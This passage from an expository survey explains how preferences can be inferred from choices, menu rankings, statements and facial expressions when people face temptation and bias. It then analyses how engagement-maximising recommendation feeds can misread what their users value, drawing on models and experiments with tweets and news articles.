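Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this formula fits anyone whose ranking of menus meets four conditions. Three are standard assumptions about rational choice. The fourth, which they call Set Betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B. Extra options can therefore make a menu worse, but they can't make it better just by keeping her choices open.

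Economists who explain her lunch by present bias say that her preferences have changed since the morning. Gul and Pesendorfer say instead that her preferences over menus stay the same all day, and that having cake in front of her makes her worse off. Their 2002 paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, adds that, in finite settings, their model can reproduce the behaviour that time inconsistency generates.

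### What meals leave out

Someone who saw only what this woman ate would learn much less. She chooses the food with the highest u + v from any menu, so her meals reveal one consistent ranking. If v(cake) is 4, she eats exactly like a woman who felt no conflict and valued cake at 6 and salad at 5. If v(cake) is 2, she looks like someone who mildly prefers salad. Observing more meals would not distinguish her from the woman without conflict, because both would choose the same food from every menu.

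Choices between menus do distinguish them, since only the tempted woman will go out of her way to find a restaurant without cake. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if she has some self-control, her ranking of menus determines both u and v, apart from the choice of scale and zero points. The ranking must cover a varied set of menus, including some that offer gambles. The three menus in the table would not be enough for a woman who gives in, because a cake with a temptation value of 40 would produce the same three numbers as one with a value of 4.

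Everyday records rarely show someone who wanted a temptation removed and then had to face it anyway. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, created that situation in a laboratory. Her 120 participants had to watch a number that changed every second and report it when prompted, for $2 per correct answer. The temptation was to read a strange personal story written by someone else in the room, which meant losing the pay for one of the five prompts. Beforehand, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a free choice during the task. Toussaert randomly selected half of them to get the free choice regardless of their ranking. The rest were more likely to get the menus they had ranked higher.

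The most common ranking, given by 43 people, put no access first, the free choice second and the story last. A woman who resists the cake but would rather not have to would rank her options in this order. The 43 made up 36 per cent of participants, but the proportion fell to 23 per cent on a stricter count that also required people to give up a little money or time for their preferred menus. Nearly everyone with this ranking expected to resist the story. Only one of those who faced the choice read it, compared with more than 20 per cent of the other participants who faced it.

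In the experiment, at least 49 participants gave initial rankings that violate Set Betweenness and so do not fit the formula, mostly because they put the free choice first. Nearly half of those who put it first would not give up any money or time to get it instead of their second choice, so some may not have cared much which they got. But others probably did want to keep their options open, which this particular function cannot represent.

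Even a complete ranking of menus may not show what a person will choose from them. Imagine another woman with the same considered ranking who never struggles against temptation. On two days out of three she is overwhelmed and eats the cake, and on the third she feels no temptation and has the salad. The full menu is worth (2 × 2 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3 to her on average, the same as to the woman who always resists, for whom resisting takes 2 off the salad's value of 5. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove more generally that any ranking of menus that fits a model of costly self-control with uncertain temptation also fits one in which people give in to whatever temptation they feel. Toussaert could tell the two apart only because she also asked people what they expected to do and observed what they did.

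### One function and one source

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula answers much of Sotala's objection about utility functions, since it can represent a woman who wants cake and would rather not have it available, though it doesn't represent how either desire feels. It weakens Nandi's conclusion about sources of evidence less, because a designer could use one function and still need several kinds of evidence to work out its numbers, as Toussaert did.

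A choice of menu can reveal a conflict, as when a dieter keeps her cupboard empty. But a naive dieter sees no reason to avoid a restaurant that serves cake, so her choice of restaurant doesn't reveal her conflict. Someone else may go to a vegetarian restaurant because she likes the food there, rather than to avoid temptation. An observer would need to ask them, or find other evidence, to know which of them was tempted.

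A function that predicts what people do may also be a bad guide to what would benefit them. In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers have already weighed the harm to themselves, so a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to others. Gruber and Köszegi value the damage to the smoker at about $30 a pack, roughly 100 times the harm to others. They calculate that the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher if smokers are even modestly present-biased. The same purchase records support either recommendation, depending on which model an economist uses.

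A household assistant that learned only from what each woman ate could make a similar mistake. For the woman who gives in, it would infer that cake is worth 6 and salad 5, and serve cake. For the woman who resists, it would correctly predict that she will eat salad, but it might treat leaving the cake on the table as harmless, although resisting it lowers her utility by 2 at every lunch. An assistant that also learned how she ranked menus would put the cake away, at least if it treated that ranking as the one that counts.

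## Inferring preferences from one kind of evidence

An assistant that sees only what a woman eats, hears only what she says, or watches only her face needs some rule to infer her preferences from that evidence. Most of the research is about choices, and economists and computer scientists have arrived at nearly the same rule for interpreting them.

### Choices as noisy attempts at the best option

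The rule is that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In symbols, the probability that someone takes an action a is proportional to

exp(α × EU(a))

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action, the average utility of its possible results weighted by how likely each one is. The number α measures how reliably she chooses. If it is 0 she picks at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how the two fields use this formula, which economists call multinomial logit and computer scientists call softmax. Economists assume that the person did pick her best option, for reasons an observer can't see, such as a headache. In machine learning, researchers build the randomness into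 the choosing itself. Neither version leaves room for a mistake that she keeps making in the same direction.

Suppose a dieter eats biscuits on five evenings of the week and fruit on two. With α at 1, the formula fits her choices if biscuits are worth about 0.92 more to her than fruit, because exp(0.92) is roughly 5/2. Under this model, she prefers biscuits, and the two evenings of fruit were errors. If she eats biscuits on only two evenings, fruit has the higher value, but the lapses are modelled as random errors, equally likely on any evening. If she lapses after working late, a more detailed model could assign biscuits a higher value when she is tired. This would predict her choices better but still leave out her opinion that the biscuits were a mistake.

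The figure of 0.92 also depends on α. If α were 2, a difference of 0.46 would fit equally well, so her choices don't show whether she has a strong preference and pursues it carelessly or has a weak one and pursues it carefully.

The formula works well for some behaviour. Rawat and Rust mention a 2008 model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers that used it to predict nearly 80 per cent of the routes in a test sample correctly. Random errors average out over many trips, but a bias does not, so more data can make an observer more confident of the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict his smoking very accurately and still fail to identify what he values.

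### The walk past the doughnut shop

In 2016, Evans and colleagues proposed inferring people's biases together with their preferences. Their program simulates many possible walkers, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future, how noisily they choose, and whether they are time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. Each restaurant has an immediate and a delayed utility, so doughnuts can be especially tempting at close range. The program then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the walkers whose simulated walks resemble the real one.

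Alice, the naive diner, heads for the vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch, so the program infers that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in. Beth may have taken a detour around the shop to avoid temptation, or because she was going to a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed, and the program allows for both explanations.

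Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how two visits to the doughnut shop can count for less than one to the café. Suppose every route passed the doughnut shop on the two walks that ended there, and there was a way round it on the third, which ended at the café. Someone who prefers doughnuts and gets her favourite 80 per cent of the time would produce this record with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Someone else prefers the café, but gives in 80 per cent of the time when she has to pass the doughnut shop and takes the detour 80 per cent of the time when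 there is one. She would produce the same record with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, four times as high. But an observer who started out thinking the first kind of person was four times as common would end up undecided.

When 50 people judged the same three walks, 27 of them (54 per cent) thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to half to show that people in general share the program's conclusion, though many of the judges clearly did more than count visits. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of each path. People who had not seen this evidence wrote their own explanations, which more often involved a false belief or a plain preference. So people seem to recognise temptation more readily when they already know what someone prefers. Agreement with human judges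 is also a weak test of accuracy, since the judges could make the same mistakes as the program. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to this test.

### Limited foresight and attention

Later researchers have modelled other human limitations. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Kim and colleagues let the planning distance vary with the situation, which raised the share of actions their model predicted correctly from 55 to 65 per cent on the road and from 63 to 72 per cent on the highway. The inferred planning distances also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness.

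However, they inferred a reward function consistent with the one from the standard method. The extra accuracy came from a better account of how people plan, and did not much change the conclusion about what people wanted.

A driver may also fail to brake for a cyclist because she hasn't noticed him. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate these attention biases from actions. They tested their method on simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points to another gap. Earlier methods, including the one by Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, but someone new to a city may choose restaurants badly because she is still finding out what she likes.

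### Many explanations of the same behaviour

All these methods start from a particular list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a program can't work out both the preferences and the biases from behaviour without such a list.

They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns her preferences into actions and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. The dieter's behaviour therefore fits some strange explanations as well as the sensible one.

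| What she prefers | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks the best option |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine |
| The opposite of everything she does | She always picks the worst option |
| Health over biscuits, though she enjoys biscuits | She gives in when biscuits are close |

Watching her for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help either. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, the first three rows are among the simplest, since each adds only a few instructions to a description of her behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of almost the same length, in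 which she wants the reverse of everything and always fails to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify when each bias operates and how strongly. Comparisons of length depend somewhat on the programming language. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observation can supply. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

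The idea that the dieter hates everything she does is hard to believe, but rejecting it requires an assumption about people. Assuming that people are roughly sensible would be enough, but we still wouldn't know whether this dieter has a sweet tooth or a weak will.

#### Waiting for a better day

The problem remains even when an observer considers only realistic explanations. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask what an observer could learn from the dates on which people file their taxes. They assume that the observer knows the exact probability of filing on each day, and that the inconvenience of filing varies randomly from day to day. Like the man who put off his report, someone who files late may only have been waiting for a convenient day. Heidhues and Strack prove that if filing becomes steadily more likely towards the deadline, the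 pattern fits any degree of present bias, including none, provided the person is either fully naive or fully sophisticated.

An observer can get a definite answer by assuming a particular distribution of costs, but the answer depends on that assumption. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias, meaning a true beta of 1. Observers who knew the mean and variance of her costs but assumed the wrong shape for the distribution would estimate her beta to be between 0.56 and 0.82. Some of these wrong models fitted so closely that the error would have been hard to detect in real data.

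It helps to know how much she would pay each day to have someone else file the return immediately. In their example, five days of these prices gave almost no information about her beta, but twenty days were enough to estimate it closely. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) instead relies on extra assumptions about preferences. Under these assumptions, a person's choices are usually enough to identify how they discount the future, but the estimates are imprecise.

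#### Two women at the gym

Even an observer who knows the bias exactly may be unable to infer the preference. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, a naive woman, here called Anna, joins the gym and then goes home without exercising. Maria, an invented second member, discounts the future in the same way and acts the same way, but she likes having a membership and gets nothing out of exercise.

| | Anna | Maria |
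|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit one step later | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining when she decides | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising once she has joined | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising without discounting | 14 | −1 |

Going home is worth 0 to both of them, so to each woman joining looks better than going home by 1 and exercising looks worse by 1. The noisy-choice formula predicts that Anna will join as often as Maria, and exercise as often as Maria, whatever the value of α, so an observer could not tell them apart however long they watched. But an assistant meant to help them get what they value, without the discounting, should encourage Anna to exercise and leave Maria alone. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in nearly all the environments they consider. If the adviser discounts the future differently from the person, every reward function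 has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but calls for different advice.

A change of circumstances could show the difference between the two women. If the gym closed for a month but kept selling memberships, Maria would buy one and Anna would not. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal her reward function up to a constant, but the proof does not cover people like Anna, who discount inconsistently.

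Economists more often assume that they know the value of one option in every situation. Researchers in one study of serialised fiction, for example, assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of 0 from then on. With ten situations and three options in each, the reward function has 30 entries but behaviour supplies only 20 independent probabilities, so fixing one entry per situation leaves 20 to find. If the assumed values are wrong, the model may still fit the behaviour perfectly, but the rewards will be wrong, and its predictions of what people would do in new circumstances may be wrong too.

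### How a known bias can help

A person's bias can make her behaviour *more* informative to an observer who knows about it. Beth's detour is an example, because a walker who felt no temptation would take the shortest route to the café, and her path would not show whether she cared for doughnuts.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this effect with simulated people. In one task, a driver had to change lanes in traffic, and an observer tried to infer which of four sets of preferences she had. Drivers who planned well ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing. Short-sighted drivers also merged, unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake the car in front. On a measure where a blind guess among the four scores 1.39 and perfect knowledge scores 0, the observer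 scored 1.38 with the far-sighted drivers and 0.69 with the most short-sighted.

In simpler simulated environments, all but one of the biases they tested improved the observer's inferences at some strength, provided the observer knew the bias. When the observer assumed that biased people were noisy but unbiased, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she has not considered a larger one further away. An observer who overlooks this will conclude that she values the small reward nearly as much as the larger one.

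An observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed random noise. This is encouraging for preference models, since psychologists know more about which biases people have than about how strong each one is in a given person. But Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system that learns people's biases in order to correct for them can also exploit them.

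### What people say

Asking Anna and Maria why they joined the gym would probably quickly show how they differ. But a system that relied only on statements would need a rule for interpreting them, just as a system that relied on choices would. Answering a question is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. "I joined to get fit" is evidence of a goal only if the listener assumes that people usually know their goals and usually try to tell the truth about them.

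Lies are the simplest way for the rule to fail. Suppose 40 of a doctor's 100 patients drink heavily, and half of those 40 deny it. Twenty patients admit to heavy drinking and 80 do not. If the doctor knows that half of heavy drinkers deny it, she can double the 20 to get the right total. She still can't tell which 20 of the other 80 are lying, so the correction would help someone planning a clinic but not someone advising a particular patient.

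People also leave out what they take for granted. Someone who asks a household robot to clear the table won't mention that it should keep the unopened letters. Gorman and Armstrong make a similar point about normative assumptions, many of which seem too trivial to state. A written record of agreement can be even less informative. Benthall and Shekman (2023) note in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that most users do not read the contracts they accept online, so a click on "I agree" is poor evidence that they wanted the terms.

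Honest people may not know the answer, like the cocaine users who thought both buttons gave them a placebo, or the gym members who expected to go twice as often as they did. In other cases there may be no settled answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also describe experiments in which people judged which of two choices was rational, heard an argument for one side, and sometimes reversed their judgement. If someone approves of a plan before hearing an argument and disapproves afterwards, an observer has to decide which judgement counts.

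When people's statements and choices disagree, comparing them does not show which is inaccurate. Kim and colleagues note that laboratory task measures of traits such as impulsivity often correlate only weakly with questionnaire answers. The questionnaires might be inaccurate, but so might the tasks, which tend to give different results when the same person repeats them.

Suppose, finally, that a dieter knows her own mind and truthfully tells her assistant that she doesn't want biscuits in the house. The assistant learns what she approves of, but not how much she enjoys biscuits or how likely she is to drive out late at night to buy some. If it plans her shopping on the assumption that she will do as she says, it will be wrong on the evenings when she needs help.

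### What faces show

People control their facial expressions less carefully than their words, but to infer what a person likes from her smiles, an observer still has to know how often she smiles when she is pleased and how often she smiles when she isn't. Gorman and Armstrong point out that even inferring anger from a red, shouting face requires an assumption, though one so familiar that people rarely notice making it.

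How much a smile reveals about whether someone likes her food depends on who is watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dinner guest likes half the dishes her friends serve. When her host is watching, she smiles at 90 per cent of the dishes she likes and, out of politeness, at 60 per cent of those she doesn't. A smile then raises the probability that she likes the dish only from 50 to 60 per cent. When she eats alone, she might smile at 30 per cent of the dishes she likes and 5 per cent of the others. A smile then means an 86 per cent chance that she likes the dish, but she rarely smiles. If she doesn't smile, there is still a 42 per cent chance that she likes it. A system that learned to read her face at dinner parties would therefore misread it when she ate alone. Better sensors would not help, because they would still record only the movements of her face.

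Even a perfect measure of pleasure would reveal little about a person's goals. It would correctly show that the dieter enjoys cake, but a system with no other information about her would keep serving it. Someone studying for an exam may look miserable for weeks while doing the work she most wants to have done. The system also wouldn't discover that the guitarist enjoys playing until she played.

### When one source is enough

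Choices alone can be enough to infer preferences when the observer's assumptions about mistakes are nearly right. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers take wrong turns, but few decide on the quick route and are then tempted to take a slow one. A dieter's choices could also reveal a good deal to an observer who understood her temptations and saw that she kept her cupboard empty, as well as what she ate.

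Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because it is hard to check whether an observer has understood someone's temptations. To test a method on real people, researchers would need to know those people's true preferences. They could learn these only from behaviour or reports, which they might misinterpret in the same way as the method.

Adding more sources does not necessarily help. Suppose the dinner guest smiles, says the food is delicious and takes a second helping. If each of these is one and a half times as likely when she likes the dish as when she doesn't, and they are otherwise independent, together they raise the probability that she likes it from 50 to 77 per cent. But if politeness produces all three, the smile raises the probability to 60 per cent and the words and the second helping add nothing. An assistant that recorded her face, her words and her choices would find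 that they all agreed, and might keep serving her the dish even if she disliked it. It would learn more from a single source that politeness does not affect, such as what she orders when she eats out alone.

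## How a feed that maximises engagement misreads its user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms make the same mistake as a host who assumes that a guest wants whatever she eats. Suppose the guest finishes a bowl of crisps, and not out of politeness. The host refills it and she finishes it again, but on the way home she wishes she had eaten fewer. Each refill made matters worse, although the same assumption would have done little harm with a bowl of salad.

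Many platforms choose what to show people based on how it affects engagement, such as how long they stay. YouTube originally used clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, but switched to watch time around 2011–2012, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Companies still use similar measures. In 2026, Meta told investors that its largest update to short-video ranking had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*.

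A company that earns money from attention may not care whether its users regret the time they spend. Kleinberg and colleagues set this problem aside by imagining a platform run solely to benefit its users, but which can observe only how long they stay.

### The two phases of a session

In the model, a user scrolls through a feed one item at a time. Four numbers describe her situation:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, so that she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
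- q is the chance, after each item, that her considered interest continues. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing to her.
- v is the average value of an item while her interest lasts.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.

Impulse here is close to wanting, and v, the value in the user's considered judgement, is close to approving. The model has no separate term for liking.

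A session begins with a phase in which the user is still interested. Her interest ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings her a net benefit of v − W. She then stays only as long as each item triggers the impulse to see another. If the last item that interested her does not, she leaves at once. This impulsive phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two phases gives:

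expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the feed becomes more moreish.

| p | Items seen with interest | Items seen on impulse | Session length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

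If p rises further, the expected benefit is negative and she stops opening the app. A platform that gradually increased the moreishness of its feed would see her sessions grow from 5 items to 15 and then stop. The last feed before she quit would look like the platform's best, although she would be no better off using it than spending the time elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

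She quits in time only because she is sophisticated and foresees that impulse will keep her scrolling. A naive user would expect to leave as soon as she lost interest, so she would expect a benefit of 10 however high p was. If p were 0.95, she would keep coming back and lose 9 per session on average.

### Better content and more compulsive content

Session length does not show whether a feed has become better or merely harder to leave. An average session of 14 items could come from the feed with a p of 0.9, which gives the user a benefit of 1. It could also come from a feed that has no appeal to impulse but holds her interest for all 14 items, which would give her a benefit of 28.

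Collecting more data on session lengths would not solve the problem. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.6, sessions average 6.5 items and the benefit is 8.5. If the two values are swapped, every session length is as likely as before, but the benefit is only 1. The platform cannot tell these two cases apart from session lengths, just as the observer at the gym could not tell Anna from Maria.

The platform may also fail to notice real improvements. The formula for session length does not contain v, so raising the value of each item from 3 to 4 would add 5 to the benefit without making sessions any longer. The platform could even prefer worse content when impulse plays no part (p = 0). If a long series of instructional videos has v = 2 and q = 0.8, and a concise series has v = 4 and q = 0.5, people watch five videos from the long series and benefit by 5, or two from the concise series and benefit by 6.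 A platform that maximised viewing would choose the long series.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can fall short of the most beneficial one in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

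#### When impulse and value rise together

Content that appeals to impulse can also be more valuable. A science video with good jokes may be harder to turn off and more worth watching. Suppose v is 3 + p instead of always 3. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 now increases the benefit from 10 to 11.5 and lengthens the session from 5 items to 6. The benefit is highest when p is about 0.55. Beyond that, the loss from extra time spent on impulse exceeds the gain from better items, and the benefit falls to 5.5 when p is 0.9. The longest sessions, of nearly 20 items, still give the user zero benefit.

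A platform that made its feed as unappealing to impulse as possible would therefore do worse than one that allowed some temptation. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has claimed that engagement and satisfaction move together in a similar way. According to Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, he said that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. (Australia was considering whether to make platforms offer such a feed, so he had a reason to defend Instagram's ranking.)

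Worthy content does no good if people don't choose it. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) mention that one of them ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. In their model, a platform should weigh how much good an item would do against how likely the person is to choose it over the alternatives. If a student is avoiding exam revision, it may be best to recommend nothing.

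### What else the platform could measure

A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If a user wanted to see 5 items and saw 14, the extra 9 correspond to a p of 0.9. But eliminating regretted use would be a poor goal, because someone who never opens the app also has no regretted use. In the example where value rises with p, even the best feed shows the user about one unwanted item per session.

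The platform could also count its users. If a change makes some people stay longer but drives others away, it has probably made the feed harder to stop scrolling.

Another test is to insert breaks, which the model treats as items that have little value, rarely trigger impulse and do not use up the person's interest. Suppose a tenth of the items are breaks, with p and v at 0 and q at 1. In the feed where p was 0.9, sessions shrink from 14 items to about 10, including the breaks, and the benefit rises from 1 to about 5. In the feed where p was 0, the breaks only reduce the benefit from 10 to 9.4. A sharp fall in use would therefore suggest that people had been staying on impulse.

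This test assumes that the rest of the feed stays the same, but real feeds adapt. On one short-video platform, celebrity videos reminding people to sleep increased late-night use by 14.75 per cent. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) attributes this to the system learning that people liked videos of celebrities.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) propose looking at how often people return to a platform, objecting that people do not simply use it or quit. They assume that a session driven by impulse makes someone more likely to return, but only briefly, whereas a valuable session has a lasting effect. They prove that, under this assumption and some technical conditions, the timing of visits can separate the two influences. They tested the method only on synthetic data. Their model also excludes long-term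 addiction, which is a serious gap because an addict's steady returns could look like those of a satisfied user.

### Users who try to steer the feed

Some users try to correct the platform's mistake themselves. In an experiment with 750 people, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*) found that participants changed how they used a music player to influence its later recommendations. Shirali (2025, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*) works out when this is worthwhile for a user whose impulses conflict with her considered interests. In his model, the algorithm maximises only engagement. The user decides deliberately whether to accept each recommendation, but how long she then stays depends on impulse.

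One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is a fan of a singer who distracts her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she listens to 10 songs whenever she accepts a recommendation of the singer and 4 whenever she accepts calm music. If she always accepts, the algorithm gets more listening by recommending the singer. To change this, she must accept the singer less than 40 per cent of the time, so that recommending the singer leads to fewer than 4 songs on average.

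Refusing costs her something, because she would have got some benefit from the singer too. Say that each recommendation she accepts is worth 5 to her if it is calm music and 4 if it is the singer. Over five recommendations, always accepting the singer gives her 20. Refusing the first and getting calm music for the other four also gives her 20. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, she must look further ahead than

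r(calm)/(r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the reward from each. If she is more short-sighted than this, she accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm has no reason to change. If the singer were worth only 1 to her, looking 1.25 recommendations ahead would be enough. Steering thus takes the most foresight when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, which is also when she has least to gain from each later recommendation.

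This calculation applies when other users' habits push the algorithm towards the singer. If enough people share her taste, the algorithm recommends calm music from the start, and she loses nothing by being ready to refuse the singer.

Shirali also shows that a small button for signalling disinterest would help, even if clicking it were a slight nuisance. The user could then signal her preference with a click while still accepting the singer just under 40 per cent of the time. If clicking lowers her utility by 0.1, she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5. Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) asked for controls of this kind, including sliders to set how much their engagement affects what they see next.

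The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that charges by use. A student may benefit from long conversations, but an engineer who wants a quick answer would have to discourage long ones.

Shirali's result is mathematical and rests on strong assumptions. Users must know what each item is worth to them, and the algorithm must know how each type of user behaves. The considered self must also be fully in control when a tempting item appears, because someone who plays the singer every time cannot send the signal, no matter how far ahead she looks.

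### The assumption about true preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues also simplify by assuming that the items in a feed are drawn at random from the same pool, so p stays constant throughout a session, and that the user can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to her. Users behave in much the same way in a version of the model where interest fades gradually instead of ending suddenly. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming present bias. In its simulations, ordering posts from most to least engaging is best for the platform but leads users to consume too much.

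The results depend most on the assumption that the considered self's ranking is the true one. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption openly, but it is open to dispute. With p at 0.9, the 9 items that the user sees on impulse count as a loss of 9 because her considered self gets nothing from them. If each were worth 1 to her, as much as her time elsewhere, she would lose nothing by seeing them and her benefit would stay at 10. If each were worth 2, her benefit would be 19, and the platform would be right to keep showing her more.

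Session length is the same in all three cases. *Recommended Selves* (2026) recounts the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that inferring preferences requires evidence beyond choices, including introspection and discussion. But if the platform asks the user afterwards whether she stayed too long, her answer will probably reflect her considered judgement, so a "yes" cannot show that the items she saw on impulse were worth nothing to her.

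## Experiments on feeds and chat assistants

The model of the scrolling user shows how session length could mislead a platform, but not how often or how badly. To find out, researchers have to measure at least two types of preference in the same people, which they have done with tweets, news articles, phone use and conversations with chat assistants.

### Tweets people engage with and tweets they ask for

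In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

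Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Participants also said they wanted the engagement-ranked tweets more, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, someone comparing one random tweet from each list would prefer the engagement-ranked one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, participants wanted the chronological ones more, by 0.18 standard deviations, so they would choose the engagement-ranked tweet about 45 times in 100.

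Engagement-ranked tweets made people angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Anger rose the most, by 0.27 standard deviations, while happiness rose by 0.12. A camera that measured only how strongly people reacted would have favoured the engagement ranking partly because it made them angrier.

The question about wanting to see similar tweets is somewhat ambiguous, because a person could answer it by considering what is worth reading or by imagining what she would enjoy. Her answer probably captures approval better than her scrolling does, but it isn't a pure measure of approval.

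Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they wanted most. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. But the simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of them came from the engagement ranking. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the results may not hold for the ranking X uses now.

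### Articles people want to read and articles they wish they wanted

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of recommending content that people approve of wanting. They first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. Participants also said how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. The researchers used these answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

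A new group of 6,488 people then answered only the questions about reading now and saving for later, for 42 of the articles. Each person received a recommendation for one of the other ten articles, chosen by one of the models or at random. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model would have picked different articles. The actual-preference models were more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, while the ideal-preference models were more likely to recommend one with personal finance tips.

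| | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

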